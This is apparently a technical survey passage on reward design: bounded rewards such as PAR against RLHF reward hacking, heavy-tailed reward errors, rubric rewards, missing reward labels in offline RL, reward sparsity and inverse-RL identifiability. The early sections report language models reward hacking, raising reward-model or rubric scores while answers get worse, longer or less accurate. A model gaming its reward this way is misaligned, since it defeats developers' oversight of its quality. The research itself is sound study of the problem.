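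A policy trained on such scores can raise them while its answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write counselling replies and short stories. The reward-model score kept rising, but quality on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the score on a creative-writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

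### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a bounded reward called Preference As Reward, or PAR. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The starting model writes M reference answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores them. An answer with score r then earns

(1/M) · [σ(r − r_ref,1) + … + σ(r − r_ref,M)].

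Each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to that reference answer. With one reference, a tied score gives a reward of 0.5, a lead of 2 points gives 0.881 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995. The first two points of lead therefore add 0.38, and the next eight add only 0.12.

PAR can change which policy is best, so it is not potential-based shaping, despite the paper's title. Suppose policy A always scores 2 above the reference, while policy B matches the reference nine times out of ten and scores 30 above it the other time. B has the higher average margin, 3 against 2, but under PAR, A earns an average of 0.88 and B earns 0.55. Favoring A is an improvement if the margin of 30 is an error in the reward model, and a loss if it reflects a superb answer.

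Fu and colleagues give two reasons for this design. The first is that very large rewards make returns vary more. PPO, a common training algorithm, uses a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and more variable returns make the critic's predictions worse and the policy updates erratic. Fu and colleagues prove that if every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With their γ of 0.999, this limit is a million, which is too high to be of much use. A simpler argument is more useful. PAR gives only one reward, at the end, and because that reward is between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 0.25.

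The second reason is that high scores are less trustworthy than low ones. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's preference probabilities with the judgments of a separate language model. The two agreed fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4, and then diverged. A reward that rises fast and then levels off gives most of its incentive where the scores are still informative. The policy starts out as the reference model, so subtracting the reference score makes it start near a lead of 0, where the curve is steepest. Versions without this subtraction had lower win rates.

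In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The reward model picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. They first found that capping the raw score and strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model each reduced reward hacking. They then compared PAR with seven alternatives after one pass through the data. The table gives the main results, with win rates adjusted for answer length.

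| Training reward | Win rate against starting model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Logarithm of σ(lead over a high reference score) | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score from five reward models merged into one | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
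| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The clipped reward failed completely, probably because its limits move. When scores rise, the running mean rises too, which raises the ceiling. Rescaling also uses moving limits and did well at first, but its win rate fell during a second pass through the data, while PAR's stayed high. The logarithmic reward has a fixed ceiling of 0 but no floor, so a very bad answer can still produce a huge negative reward.

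These figures exaggerate PAR's advantage for a developer who stops training at the right time. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

In tests on a second dataset with four base models, PAR's benefit depended on the model and the training algorithm. Under PPO, training on raw scores drove Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero, while training with PAR remained stable. Qwen3-4B never collapsed, with or without PAR. Differences were smaller under GRPO, which has no critic and compares each answer with others to the same prompt. With GRPO, Llama3.1-8B ended with a win rate of about 62% under PAR and 52% under raw scores, but Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw scores, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that PAR works largely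 by protecting the critic.

GRPO's arithmetic may also contribute. The version they used divides each answer's advantage over the group average by the group's standard deviation, which largely undoes PAR's flattening. Suppose four answers score 8, 9, 10 and 11 above the reference. Under PAR, their rewards differ by only about 0.0003, but after the division the best answer is still 0.91 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.34 for raw scores.

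In a separate test, bounding the reward delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot for empathetic conversation. When the reward was the raw score, the chatbot began to inflate its answers after about 3,000 training samples. When the reward was the probability of beating a reference answer, this began after about 4,000. Rounding that probability to 0 or 1 also delayed the problem.

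### Rare answers with enormous scores

Developers usually guard against reward hacking by penalizing the new policy for drifting from the starting model. They maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(p/q) over the new policy's answers. Here p is an answer's probability under the new policy, and q is its probability under the starting model.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail when errors in the reward have heavy tails, meaning the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the starting model produces answers scoring above t with probability 1/t³, and these scores are pure error. A new policy could produce answers scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases instead of one in a billion. This would raise the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence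 of only 0.15. If the policy instead produced answers scoring above a million in one of every 100,000 cases, the gain would still be at least 10, but the divergence would fall to 0.0003. The policy would then be almost identical to the starting model and no better, yet its measured reward would be much higher. With normally distributed errors, the first change would have a divergence of about 5,000.

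A ceiling on the reward of each answer prevents this. If no answer can earn more than 1, answers that appear 1% of the time can add no more than 0.01 to the average. The ceiling has to apply before averaging, as in PAR. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function to the average score instead does not solve the problem, because a few enormous scores can still bring the result close to the ceiling with almost no drift.

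Another remedy is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers that have become far more common than before. In the example, the order-2 Rényi divergence is 11.5 for the first policy and 18.4 for the second, so the more extreme policy now gets the larger penalty. In the paper's experiments, which used artificial heavy-tailed rewards and deliberate attacks on the score, this penalty kept the score closer to true quality than a KL penalty did.

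It is less clear that heavy tails cause the reward hacking seen so far. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and found the scores of two open reward models consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. They prove that weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher quality if quality is unbounded, errors are independent of quality, and both are light-tailed. Real reward models probably violate independence, since features that raise the score can make answers worse, and a ceiling on the score doesn't correct that.

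### Wrong rankings below the ceiling

For a given prompt, PAR never reverses the order of two answers, so a wrong answer that scores above a correct one still gets the higher reward. In the Wimbledon example, with a reference score of −19, the correct answer Farah gets 0.43 and the wrong answer Sock gets 0.55. The ceiling helps among the better-scored correct answers. Djokovic and two women's doubles champions, with raw scores from −1.3 down to −8.2, all get more than 0.9999, so the policy has almost no incentive to favour one over the others.

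*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that reward errors on the best answers do the most damage. In its model, both true quality and the reward lie between 0 and 1. If the reward exactly reverses the order of the best 40% of answers, strong optimization leads to an answer at the 60th percentile. If it ranks the top 10% correctly, the policy soon gets close to the best possible result, even if the reward misgrades most of the others.

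The same problem occurs in practice with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, so the reward has a maximum. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it examined rewarded answers for including something. Training raised the share of these criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the answers also grew longer and made more incorrect claims. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical rubrics made answers less appropriate than the untrained model's, because meeting many easy criteria could make up for missing a critical one. Grouping the criteria so that an answer had to meet several together improved appropriateness without reducing coverage.

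A 0/1 reward also prevents easy true claims from making up for a false one. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction with retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The rate of false claims in long answers fell by 39.3%, and a score for general answer quality fell by 1.4%. Rewarding the share of correct claims instead reduced that quality score by 22.8%. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound cannot explain the difference. If an answer has nine true claims and one false one, adding ten safe, true claims raises the share of correct claims from 0.9 to 0.95 but leaves the 0/1 reward at 0.

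Viswanathan and colleagues tested clipping on reward models with a known flaw, which they created by mixing preferences for correct answers with preferences for hedging words such as "possibly". When 10% of the comparisons concerned hedging, clipping the most extreme scores worked well. At 20%, it was "disastrous", and they suggest that clipping sacrificed the reward for correctness instead of limiting the hedging.

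Their own method groups answers whose scores are too close to separate reliably and rewards each group by its rank (0, 1, 2 and so on). With eight answers per prompt, this allows at most eight levels. To determine which scores are too close, it scores each answer four times with small parts of the reward model randomly switched off. Across 24 comparisons using four reward models, the method beat raw scores by more than one standard deviation in ten and was never significantly worse. All the tests used one base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

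### Differences that a ceiling hides

A bounded reward can also give the learner too little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be extremely slow when rewards barely vary across a policy's answers, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. In GRPO, the reward signal disappears when every answer in a group gets the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) studies prompts for which every answer gets the same high reward, and finds that adding constructed wrong answers to the group is the most effective way to restore the signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends 0/1 rewards only for true pass/fail tasks in which the model already succeeds some of the time.

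*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a simulation in which clipping the reward did harm. The simulated model reports its confidence and should answer only when that confidence is above 0.75. Its reward depends on the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome. Clipping made this reward constant below the threshold, so a model that should have reported much lower confidence had no incentive to go lower and stopped at 0.7499. With a stronger pull towards the starting model, it stayed above the threshold and answered when it should have declined. The clipped reward did no better than the unclipped one at any strength of pull tested.

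Extreme reward values sometimes reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits have heavy tails. If a developer clips its rewards, the agent has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

PAR has the same weakness at the bottom of its range. Suppose a policy's answers score 1 point above the reference in 95% of cases and 100 points below it in the other 5%, because those answers are dangerous. On average the policy scores 4.05 points below the reference, but its average PAR reward is 0.69, higher than the 0.5 it would get for matching the reference every time. A developer who imposes these limits needs to know that such extreme scores are errors, or that the differences they represent do not matter.

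## Filling in missing reward labels when success is rare

A robotics lab may have a million recorded steps from old projects but reward labels for only ten thousand of them. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from such a fixed log, without letting the agent act again. The unlabeled steps are useful because each one records where an action led, but standard algorithms need a reward for every step. If the lab can't pay people to label more steps, it has to fill in the missing rewards using what it already knows about the reward, such as that success is rare.

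### Zero for every unlabeled step

The simplest method gives every unlabeled step the lowest possible reward, which is 0 in a task where success earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) named this method unlabeled data sharing (UDS) in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. UDS resembles the use of r_min for hidden rewards. In that case, a single real observation replaced the assumed minimum, but in UDS the assumed zeros stay in the data and dilute the real labels.

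Suppose the charging point in the grid is worth 1 and appears in the log 100 times, with a label on 10 of those records. UDS labels the other 90 with 0, so the average reward there falls to 0.1. In general, if a state and action have true reward r and a share f of their records have labels, their average reward becomes f·r. When f is the same everywhere, the ranking of policies by value doesn't change, because every reward shrinks by the same factor. But if a second charging point is worth only 0.5 and has labels on 80% of its records, its average reward is 0.4, so it looks four times as good as the first.

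Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the value of the policy that UDS learns. The bound starts from the value of the behaviour in the combined log, adds a term for the improvement that training makes, and subtracts two errors. The first is the reward bias,

Σ (d_log(s,a) − d_π(s,a)) · (1 − f(s,a)) · r(s,a) / (1 − γ),

where d_log and d_π are the shares of time that the logged behaviour and the learned policy spend on each state and action. The second is sampling error, which comes from estimating transitions with limited data. It falls with the square root of the number of records, so adding a million similar steps to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of ten. It rises with distribution shift, the extent to which the learned policy takes actions that are rare in the log.

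Unlabeled data therefore reduces sampling error but can add reward bias. The trade-off is more favourable in long tasks because sampling error grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and reward bias only with 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, these factors are 10,000 and 100.

Yu and colleagues tested different mixtures of data on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Each test used 10,000 labeled steps and about a million unlabeled ones.

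| Source of labeled steps | Source of unlabeled steps | Labeled steps only | Zero labels | Zero labels, reweighted | True rewards for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
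| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Labeling the unlabeled steps with zero reward helped most when those steps came from a better policy than the labeled ones. It clearly hurt when the labeled steps were medium-quality and the unlabeled ones were random, since true rewards would have raised the score there. In the second row the score also fell, but it fell just as far with true rewards, so the medium-quality data caused the drop.

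The amount of data also affects how well zero labels work. With random labeled steps and only 10,000 unlabeled expert steps, zero labels scored 10.0, compared with 71.9 for true rewards. Zero labels can also hurt when labeled data is plentiful. In a door-opening task with 152,000 labeled steps, adding zero-labeled data from other tasks lowered the success rate from 14.8% to 0%.

The reweighted version keeps the zeros but changes how much each unlabeled step counts. Yu and colleagues prove that reward bias is smallest when a step's share of the data is proportional to √(d_L · d_π), where d_L is its share of the labeled data and d_π is how likely the learned policy is to take it. A step then counts heavily only if both are high. Those quantities are hard to estimate, so in practice the method compares a cautious estimate of each unlabeled step's Q-value with the median for labeled steps, and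 gives more weight to steps that score higher. This beat using the labeled steps alone in every row of the table and raised the door-opening success rate to 30.0%.

### Zeros against a learned reward model

The obvious alternative is to train a reward model on the labeled steps and let it label the rest. In four simulated tasks of opening and closing doors and drawers, zero labels did better on average:

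| Labels for the shared data | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None (shared data left out) | 33.4% |
| Learned reward model | 41.0% |
| Zeros | 56.4% |
| True rewards | 59.4% |
| True rewards, reweighted | 70.1% |
| Zeros, reweighted | 71.2% |

In two mazes with 10,000 labeled expert steps, policies trained with the reward model scored 0, while policies trained with missing rewards set to zero scored 82.7 and 33.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because zeros can only underestimate a reward. A learned model also overestimates some rewards, which leads to reward hacking.

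The reward model did not always do worse. At closing a door, it succeeded 99.3% of the time, against 12.3% for the alternative. On Hopper with medium unlabeled data, doubling the labeled expert steps from 10,000 to 20,000 cut the reward model's deficit from 12.7 points to 2.5.

Zero labels also worked when success was common. In the door and drawer tasks, about 60% of the unlabeled data was successful, mostly because a door or drawer that starts closed already counts as a success for the closing task. When Yu and colleagues filtered the data so that only 5% was successful, the zero labels became far more accurate, but the policy's success rate fell from 56.4% to 21.4%. Part of the fall may be because filtering left less data. Still, the results suggest that good behaviour in the data mattered more than correct labels.

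Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They found that on many standard datasets, offline algorithms learned good policies even when every reward was zero, random or the negative of the true one. These algorithms are pessimistic about actions the data doesn't cover, so they favour policies that stay within the data for a long time. If people stop recording when something goes wrong, the longest recordings are usually the successful ones, so staying within the data means behaving well.

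In the paper's grid example, the agent gets a reward of 1 at the key and −1 for touching lava. The recordings stop when the agent touches lava but continue while it stays at the key. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, while a policy that imitated the recordings failed.

This may account for some of UDS's success, although UDS had real labels for part of the data. Li, Misra and colleagues recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a control, to measure how much of a result comes from the dataset. They also prove that the effect depends on which policies the data allows. With a broad log that includes long recordings of bad behaviour, the learned policy depends more on the reward labels, so wrong labels do more harm.

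Later theoretical work replaces the zeros with cautious reward estimates. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) extends Provable Data Sharing, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023. The learner fits a reward function to the labeled data and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. An unlabeled step gets a low reward if it is unlike any labeled step, and a reward close to the prediction if many similar steps are labeled.

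For N₁ labeled and N₂ unlabeled episodes of H steps, with a reward described by d features, the loss in value is at most of order

H√(d/N₁) + H^(5/2)√(d/N₂),

ignoring logarithms. The two terms are equal when N₂ = H³N₁, so with ten-step episodes, unlabeled data keeps paying off until there are about 1,000 unlabeled episodes for each labeled one. After that, only more labels help much. The guarantee requires the data to cover every policy the learner might consider, which a log of one robot's habits may not do.

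### Correcting for hidden successes

Positive-unlabeled learning handles logs in which some successes are labeled and the rest of the data is an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. It trains a classifier to recognize success and uses the classifier's output as the reward. The designer also supplies η, the share of successes in the unlabeled data.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, brought the method to reward learning. If the classifier could train on labeled failures as well, its loss would be

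ηP₁ + (1 − η)N₀,

where P₁ is its average loss on known successes and N₀ its average loss on failures. N₀ is unavailable because nobody has labeled the failures. However, the unlabeled data is a mixture of successes and failures. Let U₀ be the average loss from labeling all of it as failure, and P₀ the average loss from labeling the known successes as failure. Then

U₀ = ηP₀ + (1 − η)N₀.

Solving for (1 − η)N₀ and substituting gives a loss that needs no labeled failures:

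ηP₁ + U₀ − ηP₀.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 unlabeled states are hidden successes, so η = 0.02, and the known successes look just like them. Labeling all 1,000 states 0 is right 98% of the time but mislabels every hidden success. If the classifier gives these successes probability p, then under the usual logarithmic loss the known successes contribute −0.02 ln p and the 20 false zeros contribute −0.02 ln(1 − p). The sum is smallest at p = 0.5, so the classifier gives real successes a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. The corrected loss subtracts ηP₀, which is exactly the contribution of the false zeros. This leaves −0.02 ln p, which is smallest at p = 1.

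Because of this subtraction, a large neural network can reach a negative loss by memorizing the known successes and classifying every other state as a failure. If loss is simply the share of mistakes, then P₁ and U₀ are both 0 and P₀ is 1, so the total is −0.02, even though a real error rate can't be negative. Xu and Denil therefore use a version of the loss that keeps U₀ − ηP₀ from falling below zero, apart from a small allowance for noise, so memorizing no longer lowers the loss below that of a perfect classifier.

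The correction also depends on the value the designer chooses for η. At 0.01, half of the false zeros' contribution remains and p settles at 0.5. At 0.05, the loss allows for 50 successes, so the classifier can call 30 failures successes without a penalty. The known successes must also be typical of the hidden ones. If they were all recorded in daylight, subtracting their loss may not cancel the false zeros on successes in the dark.

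Xu and Denil developed the method for an agent that learns by imitation while it acts. Earlier methods trained a classifier to separate the expert's behaviour from the agent's and rewarded the agent for looking like the expert. As the agent improves, some of its runs succeed, and a classifier trained to label them failures starts relying on irrelevant differences such as lighting. Xu and Denil treat the agent's runs as unlabeled, so the classifier no longer has to separate the successful ones from the expert's.

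Żołna, Novikov and colleagues applied the idea to fixed logs of a simulated robot arm in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020). Each task had 8,000 episodes, about a quarter of them successful, and between 161 and 298 of the successful episodes served as demonstrations. In a sliding task, the return was 214 with the correction, 173 with an ordinary learned reward, 58 with fixed labels and 312 with true rewards. The fixed labels were 1 for every state in a demonstration and 0 for every other state. For stacking a banana, the corresponding returns were 257, 232, 208 and 300.

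These results don't necessarily contradict the later success of zero labels, because the fixed labels differed from those in UDS. Żołna and colleagues had no real rewards, so they gave a reward of 1 even to the first moments of a demonstration, before the arm had done anything useful. UDS kept the true labels on its labeled steps. The two studies also used different offline algorithms, so they don't settle whether zeros or a learned reward is better in general.

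### Optimistic labels for places the agent can visit

All these methods assume that the agent can't check its guesses. If it can act again, pessimistic labels discourage it from investigating promising parts of the log.

Suppose the log contains an 18-step path from one corner of the grid to the opposite corner, and the agent doesn't know where the charging point is. If missing rewards are labeled zero, following the path appears to earn nothing. If the unvisited corner has an optimistic label of 0.5, the path is worth 0.99¹⁷ × 0.5 = 0.42 with γ = 0.99, so the agent has a reason to go there. If it finds nothing, the label falls and the agent tries another part of the log.

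Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, built an algorithm called ExPLORe on this principle. The agent starts with a log that has no reward labels and learns a reward model from its own experience. The algorithm labels each logged step with the model's predicted reward plus a bonus for unfamiliarity. The bonus comes from the gap between the outputs of two neural networks. One has fixed random outputs, and the other trains to copy them, but only on steps the agent has taken, so the gap is small for familiar steps and usually large for unfamiliar ones. The algorithm updates the labels as the agent learns, and trains the policy on the logged and new steps together.

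An ordinary exploration bonus applies to the agent's own experience, so it draws the agent to the edge of what it has already reached. Adding a bonus to the logged data can lead the agent far beyond that, along routes recorded in the log.

In tests on mazes, a simulated hand and a robot arm that learns from images, ExPLORe was the only method that largely matched an agent given the true rewards for the whole log. It beat, among others, an adaptation of UDS that gave every logged step the minimum reward. ExPLORe fell further short of the agent with true rewards when learning from images. On the hand tasks, a learned reward without the bonus did nearly as well as ExPLORe, because periodically resetting the reward model already varied its predictions enough to cause exploration.

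Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on a large maze with parts of the log removed. When they removed every step near the goal, the agent never succeeded, because the bonus gave it no reason to explore beyond the log. Adding an ordinary exploration bonus to the agent's own experience solved this. When they instead removed every step that moved towards the goal, ExPLORE still did well, but the agent with true rewards failed. No recorded path led to the goal, so true rewards could not guide that agent there, whereas optimistic labels kept the ExPLORE agent exploring until it found a path.

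### Completing a table of rewards

A fourth approach assumes that the rewards form a regular pattern with a few exceptions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?*, write the reward function as a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each action:

R = L + S + E.

L has low rank, S is zero in all but a few entries, and E is noise. A matrix has rank 1 if every entry is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. With 1,000 states and five actions, a rank-1 matrix has 5,000 entries but is determined by only 1,004 independent numbers, so the learner can infer many entries it has never seen. The method, Policy-Aware Matrix Completion (PAMC), estimates L and S from the observed rewards.

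Here "sparse reward" means that the agent rarely sees rewards, whatever their values. Shihab and colleagues prove a lower bound for rewards without any pattern. If only one of the |S|·|A| state-action pairs is rewarding, and each visit reveals its reward with probability p, finding it takes on the order of |S|·|A|/p visits. The theorem assumes that p is at most 1/(10·|S|·|A|), which is 1 in 50,000 here, so the search takes at least about 250 million visits. With structure, the number of observations can grow with r(|S| + |A|), where r is the rank, instead of with |S|·|A|. Shihab and colleagues describe this benefit as a change from exponential to polynomial difficulty, but their lower bound for rewards without structure is already polynomial.

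That gain requires several assumptions:

- **The low-rank part is spread out.** A matrix with one non-zero entry has rank 1, but observing other entries says nothing about where that entry is. A condition called incoherence excludes such cases from L.
- **Every action that the best policy takes has some chance of being observed.** The error grows as 1/√κ, where κ is the smallest of these chances, so making κ a hundred times smaller makes the error ten times larger.
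- **The learner knows the chance of observing each entry.** It gives rarely observed entries more weight, so an entry with a 1% chance counts 100 times as much as one that is always visible. In practice the algorithm has to estimate these chances.

The theorem guarantees recovery of L only. In a task with a single goal, the goal belongs to S, so the guarantee doesn't cover the reward that matters most. Low rank alone also helps little with states that have no labels. If reward depends only on the state, all five columns are identical and the matrix has rank 1, but the learner still needs a label for each of the 1,000 states. To carry labels between states, PAMC uses learned features of states and actions, so it again relies on the assumption that similar features mean similar rewards.

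PAMC also estimates how uncertain each completed reward is. If the uncertainty is too large, it replaces the estimate with an exploration bonus for the agent.

On 26 Atari games, PAMC had a mean score of 1.42, where 1 is human level, compared with 1.38 for Agent57 and 1.25 for DrQ-v2, two existing agents. The margins of error for PAMC and DrQ-v2 overlap. PAMC's score fell to 1.15 without the weights for rarely observed entries, 1.28 without the sparse part, and 1.09 without the learned features. PAMC also succeeded on 78% of 50 robot tasks, compared with 65% for the comparison agent. On Humanoid, which involves controlling a simulated human body, it didn't help, and the uncertainty check kept it from doing harm. Most of these results compare complete agents, so they don't show how accurately PAMC would label a fixed log.

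### Easier labels, harder search

Rare success makes missing labels easier to guess. If only two of the 1,000 states were successes, instead of 20, a guess of zero would be right 99.8% of the time. But rare success also makes a good policy harder to find, and correctly guessing zero does little to help because it doesn't show where the successes are.

In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) analyse this second effect by separating two kinds of sparsity. Rewards are spatially sparse if few outcomes earn a high reward, as in the grid with one charging point. They are temporally sparse if they come only after a long sequence of actions, as in chess. In their model, an agent chooses a series of velocities and earns a reward for ending close to a target, minus a penalty for effort. It learns by increasing the probability of action sequences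 that earned more reward.

Let d be the initial distance between the target and the point where the policy ends on average, measured in target widths. The agent's random exploration counts towards the width, because it helps the agent hit the target by chance. When d is large, the learning time is roughly proportional to

e^(d²/2) / d².

An agent that starts six widths away therefore takes nearly 10,000 times as long as one that starts four widths away. Far from the target, almost every attempt earns the same negligible reward, so the agent can't tell which changes are improvements. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions.

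The number of time steps, by contrast, hardly affects how long the agent takes to learn to reach the target. Temporal sparsity adds a second phase, in which the agent reaches the target but still wastes effort on the way. The final reward depends only on where the agent ends up, so only the effort penalty straightens the path. The error shrinks more slowly in this phase than during the final approach to the target, but still exponentially.

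Adjusting exploration to the distance removes most of the slowdown. If the agent explores widely when it is far from the target and less as it gets closer, learning time grows only with the cube of the distance, so starting six widths away instead of four takes a little over three times as long. But the ideal adjustment explores along the line to the target, which requires knowing the target's direction. Vastola and Rajan show that something similar can happen without this knowledge when the target's position varies from episode to episode and the agent observes features that predict it. Errors in how the agent uses those features spread its attempts over a wider area, so it hits the target more often.

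The model may understate how much temporal sparsity hurts learning. It tracks the average update over many episodes, which removes the noise that makes it hard in practice to tell which of many actions earned a final reward. The agent also chooses its whole action sequence at the start, so an early mistake never changes the situations it faces later. The model therefore doesn't cover tasks like the earlier key-and-door task.

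## Singling out one reward from demonstrations by sparsity or determinism

Demonstrations often come without reward labels, and even an unlimited number of them cannot single out one reward, because many rewards would explain the expert's behaviour. For one common model of the expert, a single formula describes all the rewards consistent with the demonstrations. A designer can use this formula to work out exactly how much of the ambiguity an assumption such as sparsity or determinism removes.

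### One free number for every state

In this model, the expert's behaviour is entropy-regularised, meaning that at every step it earns the reward r(s,a) plus λ times the entropy of its choice of action. Entropy is the average of −ln π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so a larger λ makes the expert spread its choices more evenly.

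Let V(s) be the expert's value from state s, including these bonuses, and let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] be the value of taking action a first. The best policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), and V(s) equals λ times the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials. It follows that

λ ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Substituting for Q and rearranging gives the reward:

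r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

An observer with enough demonstrations can measure π and the transition probabilities, but cannot observe the value function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any function v can take the value function's place in this formula. Each choice of v gives a different reward, and the observed policy is optimal for all of them. To prove this, they suppose that the value function of the resulting reward differs from v by g(s). Where g is smallest, it must be at least γ times an average of g over the next states, and so at least γ times its own smallest value. The minimum of g therefore cannot be negative. By the same argument, its maximum cannot be positive, so g is zero everywhere.

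Suppose an expert robot is in one of two rooms, A or B, and can stay or switch at each step. An observer sees it choose each action half the time. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, setting v to 6.93 in both rooms gives a "flat" reward of 0 for every action. Raising v(A) by 10 gives a "toll" reward of 1 for staying in A, 10 for leaving A, 0 for staying in B and −9 for returning to A. Under the toll reward, leaving A earns 9 more than staying but reduces discounted future value by 9, so the robot is as indifferent as under the flat reward.

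With 100 positions and five actions, there are 500 rewards to find. The policy gives four independent probabilities per position, or 400 numbers, which leaves one free number for each position. Two rewards that fit the same policy differ by v(s) − γE[v(s′)], which is potential-based shaping with the potential −v. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, an economic model of repeated decisions.

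An expert who always takes the best action reveals even less about the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three problems: a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and the observed behaviour may be optimal under two quite different rewards. In the entropy-regularised model, a known λ fixes the reward's scale, much as the frequency of mistakes did for comparisons.

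Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations from two experts with the same reward but different discount factors usually determine that reward up to an added constant. In the two rooms, an expert with γ = 0.8 would still choose each action half the time under the flat reward, but under the toll reward would leave A 73% of the time and stay in B 73% of the time. Without such a second expert, the observer has to assume something about the reward.

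### Preferring rewards that are mostly zero

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) first describes all the rewards that make an observed policy optimal, then selects one, favouring rewards that make the expert's actions much better than the alternatives. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that this rule needs a bound on the rewards, because otherwise doubling every reward would always widen this gap. The rule also penalises the sum of the rewards' absolute values. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty encourages a reward that is zero in all but a few states.

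Take a corridor of five cells with a charging point in the last. The expert always moves right and stays at the charging point, γ is 0.9, and each cell's reward R₁ to R₅ lies between −1 and 1. In each cell, the margin is the value of moving right minus the value of moving left once and then returning to the expert's policy. The five margins add up to

6.19R₅ − 1.80R₁ − 1.62R₂ − 1.46R₃ − 1.31R₄.

The method maximises this sum minus c times the total of the absolute rewards, where the designer chooses c:

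- With c = 0, the best reward is 1 at the charging point and −1 in every other cell.
- With c between 1.80 and 6.19, it is 1 at the charging point and 0 elsewhere.
- With c above 6.19, it is 0 everywhere, which explains nothing.

The first two rewards both make the demonstrations optimal, but they can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the corridor is longer and every cell has a button that ends the run. With −1 for every cell before the charging point, a robot seven or more steps away would press the button, because the penalties for walking would outweigh the reward for charging. With 0 for those cells, the robot would walk any distance to charge. The demonstrations contain no evidence about which reward is right, so the designer's choice of c determines which one is selected.

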